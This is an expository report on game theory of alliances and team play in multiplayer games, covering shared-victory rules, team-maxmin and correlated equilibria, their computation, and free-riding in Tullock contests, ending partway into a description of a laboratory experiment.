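# Alliances and shared victory in competitive games with many players

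## What it means for players to win together

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Its most familiar examples are two-player contests, such as chess or two-handed poker, where one side wins what the other loses. Some games with more players have a rule of shared victory, which means that more than one player can count as a winner of the same game. Several players can then win together while the rest remain their opponents. Bridge partners, for example, win or lose as a pair, and the survivors of a game of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, can end it in a draw that they share.

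Such rules differ in what each winner receives. Two allies who each receive a whole prize have much less to quarrel about than two who must fight each other for it afterwards. The main question in the rest of this report is whether allies will coordinate under a given rule, and what the players on the other side can do about it.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as having two or more players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. A strategy is a plan for what the player does at every point where she has to choose. A payoff is a number for how much she values the result. It need not stand for money, since she may also care about winning or about feeling guilty afterwards. When chance plays a part, her payoff is the average of her payoffs for the possible results, weighted by probability.

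The example here is a small game in which Ada, Ben and Cleo compete for a pot worth 1. Each secretly writes down the name of one of the other two. If two players name each other, they take the pot and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, the three draw lots for the pot, giving each an expected payoff of 1/3. Suppose for now that a winning pair splits the pot evenly.

The three payoffs then always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game, in which one player can gain only what others lose. If the total is zero, the game is called zero-sum. Subtracting 1/3 from each player's payoff makes this game zero-sum without changing any player's incentives.

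A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines this as U_i(σ_i*, σ_−i*) ≥ U_i(σ_i, σ_−i*) for every player i and every alternative σ_i, where σ_−i* stands for the other players' strategies. If three players each name one of the other two on their slips, there are eight possible outcomes. In six of these, exactly one pair name each other. In the other two, the names form a circle: Ada names Ben, Ben names Cleo and Cleo names Ada, or the reverse.

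Suppose Ada and Ben have named each other and Cleo has named Ada. Cleo gets nothing whichever name she writes. If Ben switched to Cleo, he would create a circle and get 1/3 instead of 1/2. If Ada switched to Cleo, they would form a new pair and Ada would still get 1/2. No player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium, as are the other five cases with a pair. The circles are not equilibria, because any player in a circle can move from 1/3 to 1/2 by naming the person who named her. Some pair should therefore form, but the game doesn't determine which one.

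### Why a third player matters

If Ada and Ben were alone with the pot, they would have nothing to agree on, because any gain for Ada would be an equal loss for Ben. By the minimax theorem for finite two-player zero-sum games, each would also have a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the other does. With Cleo in the game, no player can guarantee a share of the pot. If Ben and Cleo name each other, Ada gets nothing, whatever she does.

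Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) treats the ability of any two players to gain by combining against the third as the essential feature of the three-player zero-sum game, and builds its theory of larger games from there. The sociologist Georg Simmel had earlier made a similar observation about groups of people. According to Colman's *Multi-person cooperative games*, Simmel was apparently the first to point out that a majority can outvote one member in a group of three but not in a pair.

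Three players can't all have completely opposed interests. If a change is good for Ben, and Ben's interests are opposed to everyone else's, then the change is bad for both Ada and Cleo, so those two agree about it. Dafoe and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), conclude that games of purely conflicting interest are almost entirely confined to two players, because a third will typically give at least one pair a reason to cooperate, "if only against the third player". An exception would be three players fighting separate duels in which nobody can intervene, since they couldn't help each other.

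Players can help one another in this way as a team or as an alliance, which the literature does not always distinguish. A team, such as a pair of bridge partners, is a set of players whose membership is fixed before play and who win or lose together under the rules. An alliance is a set of players who choose to help one another during a game, whether or not the rules let them win together. Outsiders are players outside the team or alliance under discussion who compete with it. If Ada and Ben pair up, they are an alliance and Cleo is the outsider.

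Members of a team have what Dafoe and colleagues call pure common interest, which means that whatever raises one member's payoff raises the others'. They can still fail by misreading each other or choosing incompatible plans. But they don't have to find partners, as Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Allies have to find partners and also worry about whether they will stay.

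### Four ways to credit a joint win

Suppose that Ada and Ben have named each other and won. What each of them has won depends on the rule.

*Each ally gets a full win.* If Ada and Ben win together, each scores 1. Their total is 2 rather than 1, so the game is no longer constant-sum. Ada wants Ben to do whatever makes the pair more likely to win, and she has no reason to mind how much he benefits. Cleo cannot lure her away with a larger share, because Ada already gets a full win with Ben. If the rules allowed three winners, Cleo could join without lowering either ally's score. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch 2010), a survey of formal models, covers the case in which every ally receives the whole prize however large the alliance is. In that case, when players propose alliances in turn and foresee one another's replies, the only outcome is a single alliance of everybody.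 So under this rule, players are left out only if the number of winners is limited or there is some other source of hostility.

*The allies split the pot equally.* Now each gets 1/2, and admitting Cleo would cut that to 1/3, so the allies have a reason to shut her out. If players may make side deals, Cleo can promise Ada 0.6 and keep 0.4 for herself instead of getting nothing. The split within any pair therefore depends on what its members could get in the other pairs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered all three possible pairs at once and asked how each would have to divide its gain so that neither partner deserts. In a game this symmetrical, each partner gets half, because if one insists on more, the other can leave and split equally with the third player.

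By the same reasoning, players may depart from a division set by the rules. Suppose the rules give Ada 0.8 and Ben 0.2 of what they win together, but Ben could get 0.3 by winning a smaller pot with Cleo. Ada then does well to give Ben a little over 0.1 from her own share to keep him. Under any such split, she wants Ben to stay loyal for a small share and the outsider to have little to offer him.

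*The allies split by contribution, or fight again.* If Ada put in three units of effort and Ben one, a split by contribution gives her 3/4 and him 1/4. Ada wants Ben to contribute enough to beat Cleo, but every unit he adds reduces her share. Bloch reports a formula by Shmuel Nitzan that mixes this rule with the equal one: an ally's share is (1 − α) times her part of the alliance's effort, plus α divided by the number of allies. At α = 1 the split is equal. At α = 0 it follows contribution alone, and the alliance makes no difference in a contest, the standard model in which each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort. If Ada, Ben and Cleo put in efforts a, b and c, the pair wins with probability (a + b)/(a + b + c), and Ada gets a/(a + b) of the winnings. Her expected share of the prize is the product of the two, a/(a + b + c), which is the same as her chance of winning if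 she had fought alone.

When the players' strengths are fixed and equal, an alliance does not improve either ally's chance of winning if the two must fight each other afterward. Ada and Ben together beat Cleo with probability 2/3, and each then beats the other with probability 1/2, so each wins overall with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without the alliance. Bloch, following the economist Kai Konrad, calls this the paradox of alliance formation. Such an alliance helps its members only if two players together are stronger than the sum of their separate strengths.

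In the naming game they are, since a pair always beats the third player. But a second fight may also cost something. Suppose each ally chooses how much to spend on it, and her chance of winning equals her share of the total spending. Each does best to spend 1/4 of the pot. She then wins 1/2 on average and keeps 1/4 after her spending, which is less than the 1/3 from drawing lots. In every case with a pair, the ally whom the outsider has not named now gains by breaking the pact and creating a circle, and nobody in a circle wants to form a pair. Changing only the rule for dividing the win has therefore made stable alliances unstable. Under this rule, an ally would like her partner to help win the first fight but come out of it weak, so she would prefer the outsider to attack him.

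*Stable Winning Coalitions* (Loeb, 1996) shows that players can have a basis for cooperating even when only one of them can finally win, in games without chance or simultaneous moves. Loeb's example is nim, in which players take turns removing one or more stones from a single pile and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose three people face a pile of one and a pile of two. If the player to move clears either pile, the next player can take everything left and win. If she instead takes one stone from the pile of two, two single stones remain, so the next player must take one and the third player takes the other. She cannot win, but she decides which of her opponents does. Loeb calls those two opponents a stable coalition because together they can ensure that one of them wins, and each has some prospect of being the winner, depending on the outsider's play.

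In the pot example, this means that Ada and Ben shut Cleo out, and Cleo then picks which of them takes the whole pot. If she picks at random, each ally can expect half the pot, as under the equal split. Ada needs Ben to hold firm against Cleo. But unlike under the equal split, she also has a reason to court Cleo, who can't win, because she wants Cleo to choose her over Ben. *Agent Island* (2026), a test for AI systems, has this structure. Seven AI players confer in private and vote one another out over five rounds, and the eliminated players then elect the winner from those who remain.

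### Social dilemmas and free-riding

Allies may not work together even when both would gain from it. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from Axelrod and Hamilton's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). Ada's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ada defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

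If Ben cooperates, Ada gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her either way, and the same is true for Ben. In the only Nash equilibrium, both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

The prisoner's dilemma is one kind of social dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each is tempted to defect or fears being exploited. Hughes and colleagues give the exact conditions for two players. Both must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and to cooperating alone. At least one of two motives, greed or fear, must also be present. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with one (5 against 3 in the table), and fear means that mutual defection is better than being exploited (1 against 0). The prisoner's dilemma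 has both motives. Other social dilemmas have only one, and a remedy for greed may not work against fear.

Among allies, the temptation is often to free-ride, which means sharing in the benefit of a common effort while leaving the work to one's allies. In a variant of the example, a pact alone no longer wins, and Cleo keeps the pot unless the allies work for it. Each ally who works raises the pair's probability of taking the pot by 0.4 and loses 0.3 to the effort. Under the equal split, Ada's work brings her half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 she loses, so she leaves the work to Ben. Ben reasons the same way, and both end with 0, though each would have had 0.1 if both had worked. If only one works, the worker loses 0.1 and the other gains 0.2, so the four payoffs are in the same order as in the table above.

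If each ally is instead credited with a full win, Ada's own work is worth the whole 0.4 to her. She and Ben both work, and each ends up with 0.5. But free-riding returns even with full credit if working subtracts 0.5 from a player's payoff.

Cleo keeps the pot for certain if neither ally works, and with probability 0.2 if both do. No change can benefit everyone in a constant-sum game, but two players can gain at the expense of a third. If they fail to do so, the third keeps what they would have taken. Hughes and colleagues call this kind of social dilemma, between would-be allies inside a larger constant-sum game, an alliance dilemma.

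### Learning from reward

Much of the recent evidence on alliances comes from computer programs trained to play games by reinforcement learning. Such a program, usually called an agent, acts in a game, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. It is trained to maximise its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting slightly less. When several agents learn at once, each one's best behaviour depends on what the others are learning to do. In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself.

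The programmer decides how to credit such an agent for a joint win when writing the reward. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, that train on party games such as Werewolves. Four to six players are split into a majority team and a hidden minority team, and all identities are secret. The training signal is whether a player's side won or lost. This applies the full-win rule to a team, but the models must still work out who their teammates are.

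## How a fixed team with one payoff plays against an adversary

Teammates who always receive the same payoff have no reason to shirk or change sides, but they can still fail to coordinate. Game theorists study this problem in adversarial team games, where a team with one shared payoff plays a zero-sum game against an opponent, usually a single outsider called the adversary. In the card play of bridge, for example, two defenders form a team against the declarer, and the rules forbid them to talk. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) adds the examples of poker players who collude against a target, and of park staff, police and volunteers who try to intercept illegal loggers in Madagascar with little contact among themselves.

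### A game of heads or tails

Ada and Ben are now a team and Cleo is the adversary. Each of the three secretly chooses heads or tails. The team scores 1 if Ada and Ben match each other and differ from Cleo, and 0 otherwise. Cleo loses as many points as the team scores.

If Ada and Ben always choose heads, Cleo can keep them from ever scoring by choosing heads too, so they have to be unpredictable. Let Ada choose heads with probability p and Ben, independently, with probability q. If Cleo chooses tails, the team scores when both teammates choose heads, which has probability pq. If Cleo chooses heads, the team scores when both choose tails, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The team can guarantee only the smaller of these probabilities. At p = q = 1/2, both are 1/4.

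No other choice of p and q guarantees more. The product of the two numbers is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Both p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and the two numbers can't both exceed 1/4.

Ada and Ben fail to match half the time. They can avoid this by tossing a coin before the game, out of Cleo's sight, and both choosing whatever it shows. They then always match, and Cleo differs from them half the time, which guarantees the team 1/2. The team can't guarantee more, because Cleo can toss a coin of her own, and then even a pair that always matches scores only half the time.

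Each teammate still chooses heads half the time, but their choices are now linked. A joint plan that links choices in this way is called a correlated strategy. The coin has to stay secret from Cleo. If she saw it, she would copy it and the team would score 0, which is worse than if the teammates randomised separately.

### Team-maxmin equilibrium

The standard solution for teammates who randomise separately comes from von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the team gets the highest expected payoff that it can guarantee without correlation. In a game with n players, let player n be the adversary, let s_i(a_i) be the probability that teammate i takes action a_i, and let U be the team's payoff. Writing a_T for the list of all the teammates' actions, the value to the team is

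v_ind = max over s_1, …, s_{n−1} of min over a_n of Σ_{a_T} s_1(a_1) × … × s_{n−1}(a_{n−1}) × U(a_T, a_n).

The correlated version replaces the separate probabilities with a single distribution p over the teammates' joint actions:

v_cor = max over p of min over a_n of Σ_{a_T} p(a_T) × U(a_T, a_n).

In the first formula, the probability of a joint action must be a product of individual probabilities. With the secret coin, both teammates choose heads with probability 1/2 and both choose tails with probability 1/2, and no such product gives this distribution.

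An ordinary Nash equilibrium guarantees the team much less, because it rules out only changes that one player could profitably make alone. Suppose all three players choose heads, so the team scores 0. If Ada or Ben alone switches to tails, the two no longer match and the team gains nothing. Cleo has no reason to switch either. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although Ada and Ben would score if they switched together. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) uses a game of this kind to show that the team's worst Nash equilibrium can be infinitely worse, as a ratio, than its best, which is the team-maxmin equilibrium. The team-maxmin equilibrium is also unique except in degenerate cases, so the teammates don't usually have to choose among several. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the proof that a team-maxmin equilibrium exists to certain games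 with infinitely many actions.

With correlation, it also makes no difference whether the team or the adversary announces its probabilities first, just as the minimax theorem guarantees for two players in a zero-sum game. The order does matter to a team that randomises separately. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) demonstrates this with the heads-or-tails game, except that its teammates must match the adversary, whereas Ada and Ben must both choose the side Cleo doesn't. If Cleo had to announce her probabilities first, Ada and Ben could both pick the side she was less likely to choose and score at least 1/2, even without a shared coin. If they had to announce theirs first, they could secure only 1/4 without the coin. With the secret coin, the team gets 1/2 either way.

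### What a team loses without correlation

Basilico and colleagues measure the loss by the ratio v_cor/v_ind, with all payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. They prove that with n players, counting the adversary, and m actions each, the ratio is at most m^(n−2). Some games reach this bound.

In one such game, n − 1 teammates and an adversary each choose one of m actions, and the team scores 1 if everyone chooses the same action and 0 otherwise. If the teammates share a random draw, they can all choose the same action, which matches the adversary's with probability 1/m. If they randomise separately, each has to choose evenly among the m actions, and they all match the adversary with probability 1/m^(n−1). Two teammates with two actions each therefore score 1/2 on average with a shared draw and 1/4 without one. For four teammates with ten actions each, the averages are 1/10 and 1/10,000.

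Basilico and colleagues show that no game is worse than this by turning a correlated plan into separate ones. One teammate plays each action as often as she does under the plan. Each of the others picks with equal probability among the actions that the plan ever assigns to her. If the plan used some combination of actions with probability x, the first teammate plays her part in it with probability at least x, and each of the n − 2 others plays hers with probability at least 1/m. The combination therefore still occurs with probability at least x/m^(n−2). Since no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least 1/m^(n−2) of its score.

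The loss was far smaller in games with random payoffs. In three-player games with many actions, the ratio averaged about 1.15, and it stayed close to 1 even with five players. These figures are, if anything, too high, because v_ind could often be computed only approximately. The main exception was a class of games about price competition between firms, where correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew. A shared coin helps a team that has to coordinate and be unpredictable at the same time, and games with random payoffs may rarely require both.

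### Agreement before play and talk during play

In a game with several moves, teammates can learn things during play, so it matters when they can communicate. Farina pictures agreement before play as a set of sealed envelopes. Each envelope holds a plan for every teammate that covers every situation she might face. Just before the game, the team draws one envelope at random, and each teammate follows her plan. The teammates can make the draw without meeting if each feeds the reading of a common clock into the same random-number generator.

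Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, call this arrangement a correlation device. They contrast it with a communication device, which works during the game. Each teammate privately reports what she has seen, and the device recommends her next action based on all the reports so far.

Adding a third teammate, Dan, who makes no choices, shows the difference. Cleo now moves first, and Dan sees whether she has chosen heads or tails. If he can tell Ada and Ben in private, the team always scores. If the team can only agree on a plan beforehand, his knowledge doesn't help and the guarantee is still 1/2. If Ada and Ben randomise separately, the guarantee is 1/4. If v_com is the value with private communication during play, then v_com ≥ v_cor ≥ v_ind in every such game.

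Celli and Gatti use games with a lookout like Dan, whom they call a spy, to show that the benefit of talking can grow without limit. In some games with L possible endings, a team that can talk privately scores L/2 times as much as a team whose members randomise separately. In others, it scores √L times as much as a team with a prearranged plan. In random games, however, they too found that the losses from not communicating were extremely small.

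### One player who forgets

If teammates can talk privately throughout the game, they can pool everything they know and act as a single player. A team that can only agree on a plan beforehand can't be treated the same way when its members have private information. Suppose Ada and Ben play poker against Cleo, and a coordinator makes the decisions for both. The coordinator knows only Ada's card when acting for Ada, and must forget it and know only Ben's when acting for Ben. Game theorists say that such a player has imperfect recall.

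Kuhn's theorem states that a player with perfect recall can do just as well by randomising afresh at each decision as by picking a complete plan at random beforehand. This fails for a player who forgets. In the heads-or-tails game, the coordinator chooses for Ada, forgets what she chose, and then chooses for Ben. The team gets 1/4 if the coordinator tosses a new coin for each choice, but 1/2 if she draws a complete plan at random before the game.

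Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* that the conversion also works in reverse. Any two-player zero-sum game in which players forget things, but never how many moves have been made, can be turned into a team game by assigning each of a player's decision situations to a different teammate. A method for solving either kind of game can therefore be used to solve the other.

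### When the adversary can hear

Cleo does no harm by overhearing Dan in the lookout game because she has already made her choice, but eavesdropping matters when she has yet to act. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, chance picks heads or tails and only Ada sees the result. She calls out "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. Ben and Cleo both hear her and then guess the result. The team wins if Ben is right and Cleo is wrong.

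If Ada and Ben have no shared secret, Cleo can learn as much from Ada's call as Ben can. Here p is the chance, given Ada's call, that the result was heads, and q is the chance that Ben guesses heads. By the same arithmetic as before, the team wins at most 1/4 of the time.

A secret coin toss before the game solves the problem. If it lands heads, Ada will tell the truth and Ben will believe her. If it lands tails, Ada will lie and Ben will guess the opposite of what she says. Ben is now always right, while Cleo hears a call that is false half the time and learns nothing from it. The team wins 1/2 of the time, as often as if Ada had whispered the answer to Ben. (Carminati and colleagues count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so in their terms the value rises from −1/2 to 0.)

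The toss is the key to a code. The code works perfectly here because Ada risks nothing by making her call, and the call has no other effect on the game. A colluding poker player who signals through bets has to risk money.

### What is hard to compute

How hard it is to find a good team strategy depends on which equilibrium one wants. A problem is usually called tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

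| What teammates can do | Value in the lookout game | Difficulty against one adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise separately | 1/4 | NP-hard, even when everyone moves once |
| Draw a joint plan before play | 1/2 | NP-hard in games with private information |
| Talk privately during play | 1 | Polynomial time |

A team does best when its members can talk privately, and this case is also the easiest to compute. Celli and Gatti merge the team into one well-informed player and solve the resulting two-player game by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints.

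Linear programming also finds the best correlated strategy when everyone moves once and at the same time, although the list of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of teammates. Private information makes the problem much harder, because a joint plan must name an action for every hand each teammate might hold. Even with no opponent, finding the best plan for a single forgetful player is NP-hard, as Carminati and colleagues point out.

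The problem is easier when teammates see the same things, except possibly one another's moves. Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues (2021) proved in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* that a correlated equilibrium for the team can then be found in polynomial time. Their example is Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid simultaneously.

Finding the best strategies for teammates who randomise separately is hard even in one-shot games, because averaging good strategies can produce a bad one. Teammates who need to match can use an excellent correlated plan that mixes "both heads" and "both tails", but if they average their individual probabilities and randomise separately, they often fail to match. A program that improves one teammate's strategy at a time can get stuck where all three players choose heads. Basilico and colleagues show that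 such a program has no worst-case guarantee if it starts from fixed actions. With a general-purpose optimiser and an hour per game, they usually found the exact team-maxmin equilibrium for three players with up to 15 actions each. With four or five players, they could do this only for games with up to 5 actions each.

Settling for any Nash equilibrium makes the computation easier. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for finding an approximate one, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. The paper also shows that, for very high precision, the problem is complete for CLS, a class of problems that one can tackle in small steps that each improve some measure of progress. But the algorithm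 may return a poor equilibrium, such as the one in which everybody chooses heads. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals) addresses the same task for a team with several adversaries.

The problem is harder still when the adversary is also a team. A given strategy is easy to evaluate against Cleo alone because her best reply is easy to find, but finding an opposing team's best reply is itself NP-hard. Carminati and colleagues prove that finding the best correlated strategy against a team is complete for the class Δ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems one could solve in polynomial time with a device that instantly answered any question in NP. When teammates randomise separately, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which contains Δ₂ᵖ and is probably larger.

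### Computing a correlated strategy

Many programs use column generation to avoid listing every joint plan. They start with a few plans and add a new one only when it would help.

1. Start with a single joint plan, "both heads".
2. Solve the small game in which the team can use only the plans on its list. Cleo always chooses heads, and the team gets 0.
3. Search all possible joint plans for the best one against Cleo's current strategy. Against heads, it is "both tails", which scores 1. Add it to the list.
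4. Solve the small game again. The team now mixes its two plans equally, Cleo mixes heads and tails equally, and the team gets 1/2.
5. Search again. No plan scores more than 1/2 against Cleo's new strategy, so the current mixture is the best correlated strategy.

The program never had to list the two mismatched plans. Leaving plans out helps much more in larger games, because some equilibrium always uses only a small number of plans, as Celli and Gatti proved. The search in step 3 remains NP-hard when teammates have private information, and it takes up most of the computation. Zhang and colleagues reduced that computation by letting one teammate randomise within each listed plan while the others follow fixed instructions. Their program ran several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones on large games.

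Carminati and colleagues instead turn the forgetful coordinator into a player who never forgets. At the poker table, she can see the bets but none of the cards, so she gives Ada an instruction for every card Ada might hold, such as "bet with a king, otherwise pass". Ada follows the instruction for the card she has. If Ada passes, the coordinator rules out every deal in which Ada has a king. She then gives Ben instructions in the same way.

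Everything the coordinator knows is common knowledge within the team, so she never has to forget anything. The result is an ordinary two-player game that standard programs can solve. The team can play without an actual coordinator by drawing one of her complete plans before the game. Each teammate then privately works out what she would say.

The drawback is the number of possible instructions. With two actions and eight possible cards, the coordinator has 2⁸ = 256 possible instructions at a single turn, and with twelve cards she has 4,096. Three-player Kuhn poker, a toy game in which each player holds one card, has 8,401 positions when the deck has eight ranks, while the coordinator's version has about 618 million.

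The 2026 paper shrinks this description by merging histories that leave the coordinator with the same possible deals. This works because what can happen next depends on which deals she still considers possible, not on how she ruled out the others. In the eight-rank game, merging reduces the description of the team's decisions to 1.8 million entries. The program builds this smaller version directly, without first writing out the larger one.

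Carminati and colleagues compared their program with a leading column-generation program on games with two teammates and one adversary. The times below are for finding a solution within 0.0001 of equilibrium, including preparation.

| Game | Positions | Merged representation | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 98 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | Out of memory | 1.4 seconds |
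| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 2.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets a round | 1,299,005 | 43 seconds | Over 6 hours |

The length of the game matters less to the new method than how much teammates might not know about each other. The Leduc game is the largest in the table, but each player can hold only one of two ranks. The merged representation has at most about |H| × (b + 1)^(k+1) entries for each side, where |H| is the number of positions, b is the largest number of actions at any turn, and k measures how much private information the coordinator might forget. In card games like these, k is at most the number of teammates times the number of hands each could hold. It is 4 in the Leduc game and 24 in the twelve-rank Kuhn game.

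Full-sized poker is far too large for these exact methods. In Texas hold'em between two teams of two, k can reach 2,652. Carminati and colleagues also show that, under standard complexity assumptions, no method can avoid this growth in every game. Faster methods are still possible for particular games. *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) reports a different way of building the coordinator's game that ran 183 to 694 times faster than an earlier one on small poker games.

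### Learning to use a shared signal

All these methods need a complete description of the game. Reinforcement learning doesn't, but agents that learn separate strategies are still limited because they randomise separately. However long they train, they can't get more than 1/4 in the heads-or-tails game against an adversary who plays the best reply.

Cacciamani and colleagues gave their agents a shared signal, a number drawn at random before each game and shown to every teammate. The signal has no meaning at first, so the agents have to learn one. The teammates first practise in an easier version of the game, where they can see each other's moves, and a program records what they do. The program then deletes the extra information from the records and trains a neural network for each teammate to reproduce the recorded play from the signal and that teammate's own observations. It also learns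 how often to send each signal, and it penalises the networks for acting randomly once they have received one.

One test was a matching game in which the team scored 100 if all three players chose left, 50 if all three chose right, and 0 otherwise. The teammates' best correlated strategy is to go left together with probability 1/3 and right together with probability 2/3, which guarantees an average of 33.3. If they randomise separately, they can guarantee only about 17. Agents trained with a shared signal came close to the optimum in this game and a longer version. Three existing methods did not, including one that also used a shared signal.

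In a second test, two guards had to arrive together at whichever of four sites an attacker chose, without knowing the choice. The networks learned to match each signal to one site. Their reward reached the optimum, which corresponds to stopping one attack in four. Guards who picked sites separately could guarantee stopping only one in sixteen.

Both games are very small, and in each the teammates have the same information about the adversary. Cacciamani and colleagues' proof for their training method covers only games where teammates share information in this way. If each teammate holds private cards, training with shared information can teach moves that depend on knowledge the players won't have in the real game.

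### The assumption of identical payoffs

A coordinator can stand in for the whole team as a single player only because the members have identical payoffs, a condition that *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) makes explicit. If Ada gained more than Ben when both chose heads, they would disagree about how often the coin should come up heads. And if following the plan took effort from Ben but not from Ada, he might do better by ignoring it.

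## Free-riding when allies pay for a common effort

Players who win together often have to contribute effort individually, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Economists usually study this problem with the contest model from the first section, called the Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock. It works like a raffle in which each unit of effort buys one ticket and nobody gets a refund.

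### Four contests for the same prize

Ada, Ben and Cleo compete for a prize worth V and care only about money. They spend efforts a, b and c, which total S.

When the three players compete separately, Ada's expected payoff is V × a/S − a. More effort raises her chance of winning at the rate (b + c)/S², so it raises her expected winnings at the rate V(b + c)/S². She does best to add effort until this rate falls to 1, because each unit of effort also subtracts 1 from her payoff. The same holds for Ben and Cleo. If all three put in x, then V × 2x/(3x)² = 1, which gives x = 2V/9. Each wins one time in three and expects V/3 − 2V/9 = V/9, and their combined effort uses up two-thirds of the prize's value.

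*The allies split the prize equally.* Ada and Ben now pool their efforts and win with probability (a + b)/S. Another unit from either ally raises that probability at the rate c/S². But each ally gets only V/2 from a win, so the unit is worth (V/2)c/S² to the ally who contributes it. Another unit from Cleo is worth V(a + b)/S² to her. In equilibrium both amounts equal 1, so the allies together spend V/9, half of Cleo's 2V/9, and win one time in three. If they contribute equally, each expects V/6 − V/18 = V/9. Cleo expects 2V/3 − 2V/9 = 4V/9.

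The equilibrium fixes the allies' total contribution but not how they split it. If Ben contributes all of it, Ada has no reason to add anything. She then expects V/6, while he expects V/18 after subtracting his contribution.

*The allies fight over the prize.* If Ada and Ben beat Cleo, they then compete with each other for the whole of V. As in the earlier pot example, each spends a quarter of the prize and nets a quarter on average, so beating Cleo is worth only V/4 to each of them. Together they therefore spend V/25 against Cleo's 4V/25 and win one time in five.

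Now suppose each ally gets a full win, so that winning is worth V to each of Ada, Ben and Cleo. Both sides spend V/4, and each side wins half the time. If Ada and Ben split their side's spending equally, each expects a net gain of V/2 − V/8 = 3V/8, while Cleo expects V/2 − V/4 = V/4.

| Rule | Ada and Ben's total effort against Cleo | Cleo's effort | Chance that Cleo loses | Ada and Ben each expect | Cleo expects |
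|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate players | 4V/9 | 2V/9 | 2/3 | V/9 | V/9 |
| Allies split the prize | V/9 | 2V/9 | 1/3 | V/9 | 4V/9 |
| Allies fight over the prize | V/25 | 4V/25 | 1/5 | 3V/100 | 16V/25 |
| Each ally gets a full win | V/4 | V/4 | 1/2 | 3V/8 | V/4 |

Every alliance in the table wins with probability v/(v + V), where a win is worth v to each ally and V to Cleo.

### Dividing the prize and free-riding

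Giving each ally a full win removes any quarrel over the prize, but Ada and Ben still free-ride. When Ada decides whether to spend another unit, she counts the V she might win and ignores the V Ben might win. If the two chose their total effort together, they would count 2V, spend 4V/9 against Cleo's 2V/9, and win two times in three. Each would then expect 4V/9, net of effort. When they choose separately, each expects nearly a sixth less.

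Allies who stop free-riding still have to divide the prize. If Ada and Ben split V equally but choose their effort together, they act like one player competing for the whole prize. Each side spends V/4, and the allies win half the time. Each ally expects a net gain of V/8, only slightly more than the V/9 each gets when they free-ride.

Dividing the prize and free-riding therefore weaken alliances separately, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. Crediting both allies with a full win helps them far more than joint planning does, but partly because the rule creates a second prize. Someone who writes the rules of a game, or the reward for artificial teammates, can add a second prize freely, but allies can't duplicate a territory or a sum of money they have captured.

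When the prize is fixed, Ada and Ben have no apparent reason to ally. If they ally and agree to split it equally, the chance that one of them beats Cleo falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Neither gains anything, and Cleo's expected payoff quadruples. If they expect to fight each other over the prize, each does much worse than alone. Economists call this the alliance formation puzzle. It is a harsher version of the paradox Bloch described for players of fixed strength, whose chances didn't change when they allied.

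The allies break even under the equal split only because total spending by all players halves. Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, likewise finds that free-riding within alliances tends to make the conflict less severe.

### Brothers in arms

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in Arms*, tested these predictions on 240 students in Munich. In most sessions, two players formed an alliance against a third for a prize of 450 tokens, worth 10 euros. Each player chose an effort between 0 and 250 tokens and paid it whether they won or lost. An on-screen wheel of fortune, with segments proportional to each side's effort, then picked the winner. Players could not talk to each other. They kept the same roles for all 12 rounds, while the computer repeatedly drew new partners and opponents for them.

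Each student took part in one of four treatments:

- *Share:* victorious allies split the prize equally.
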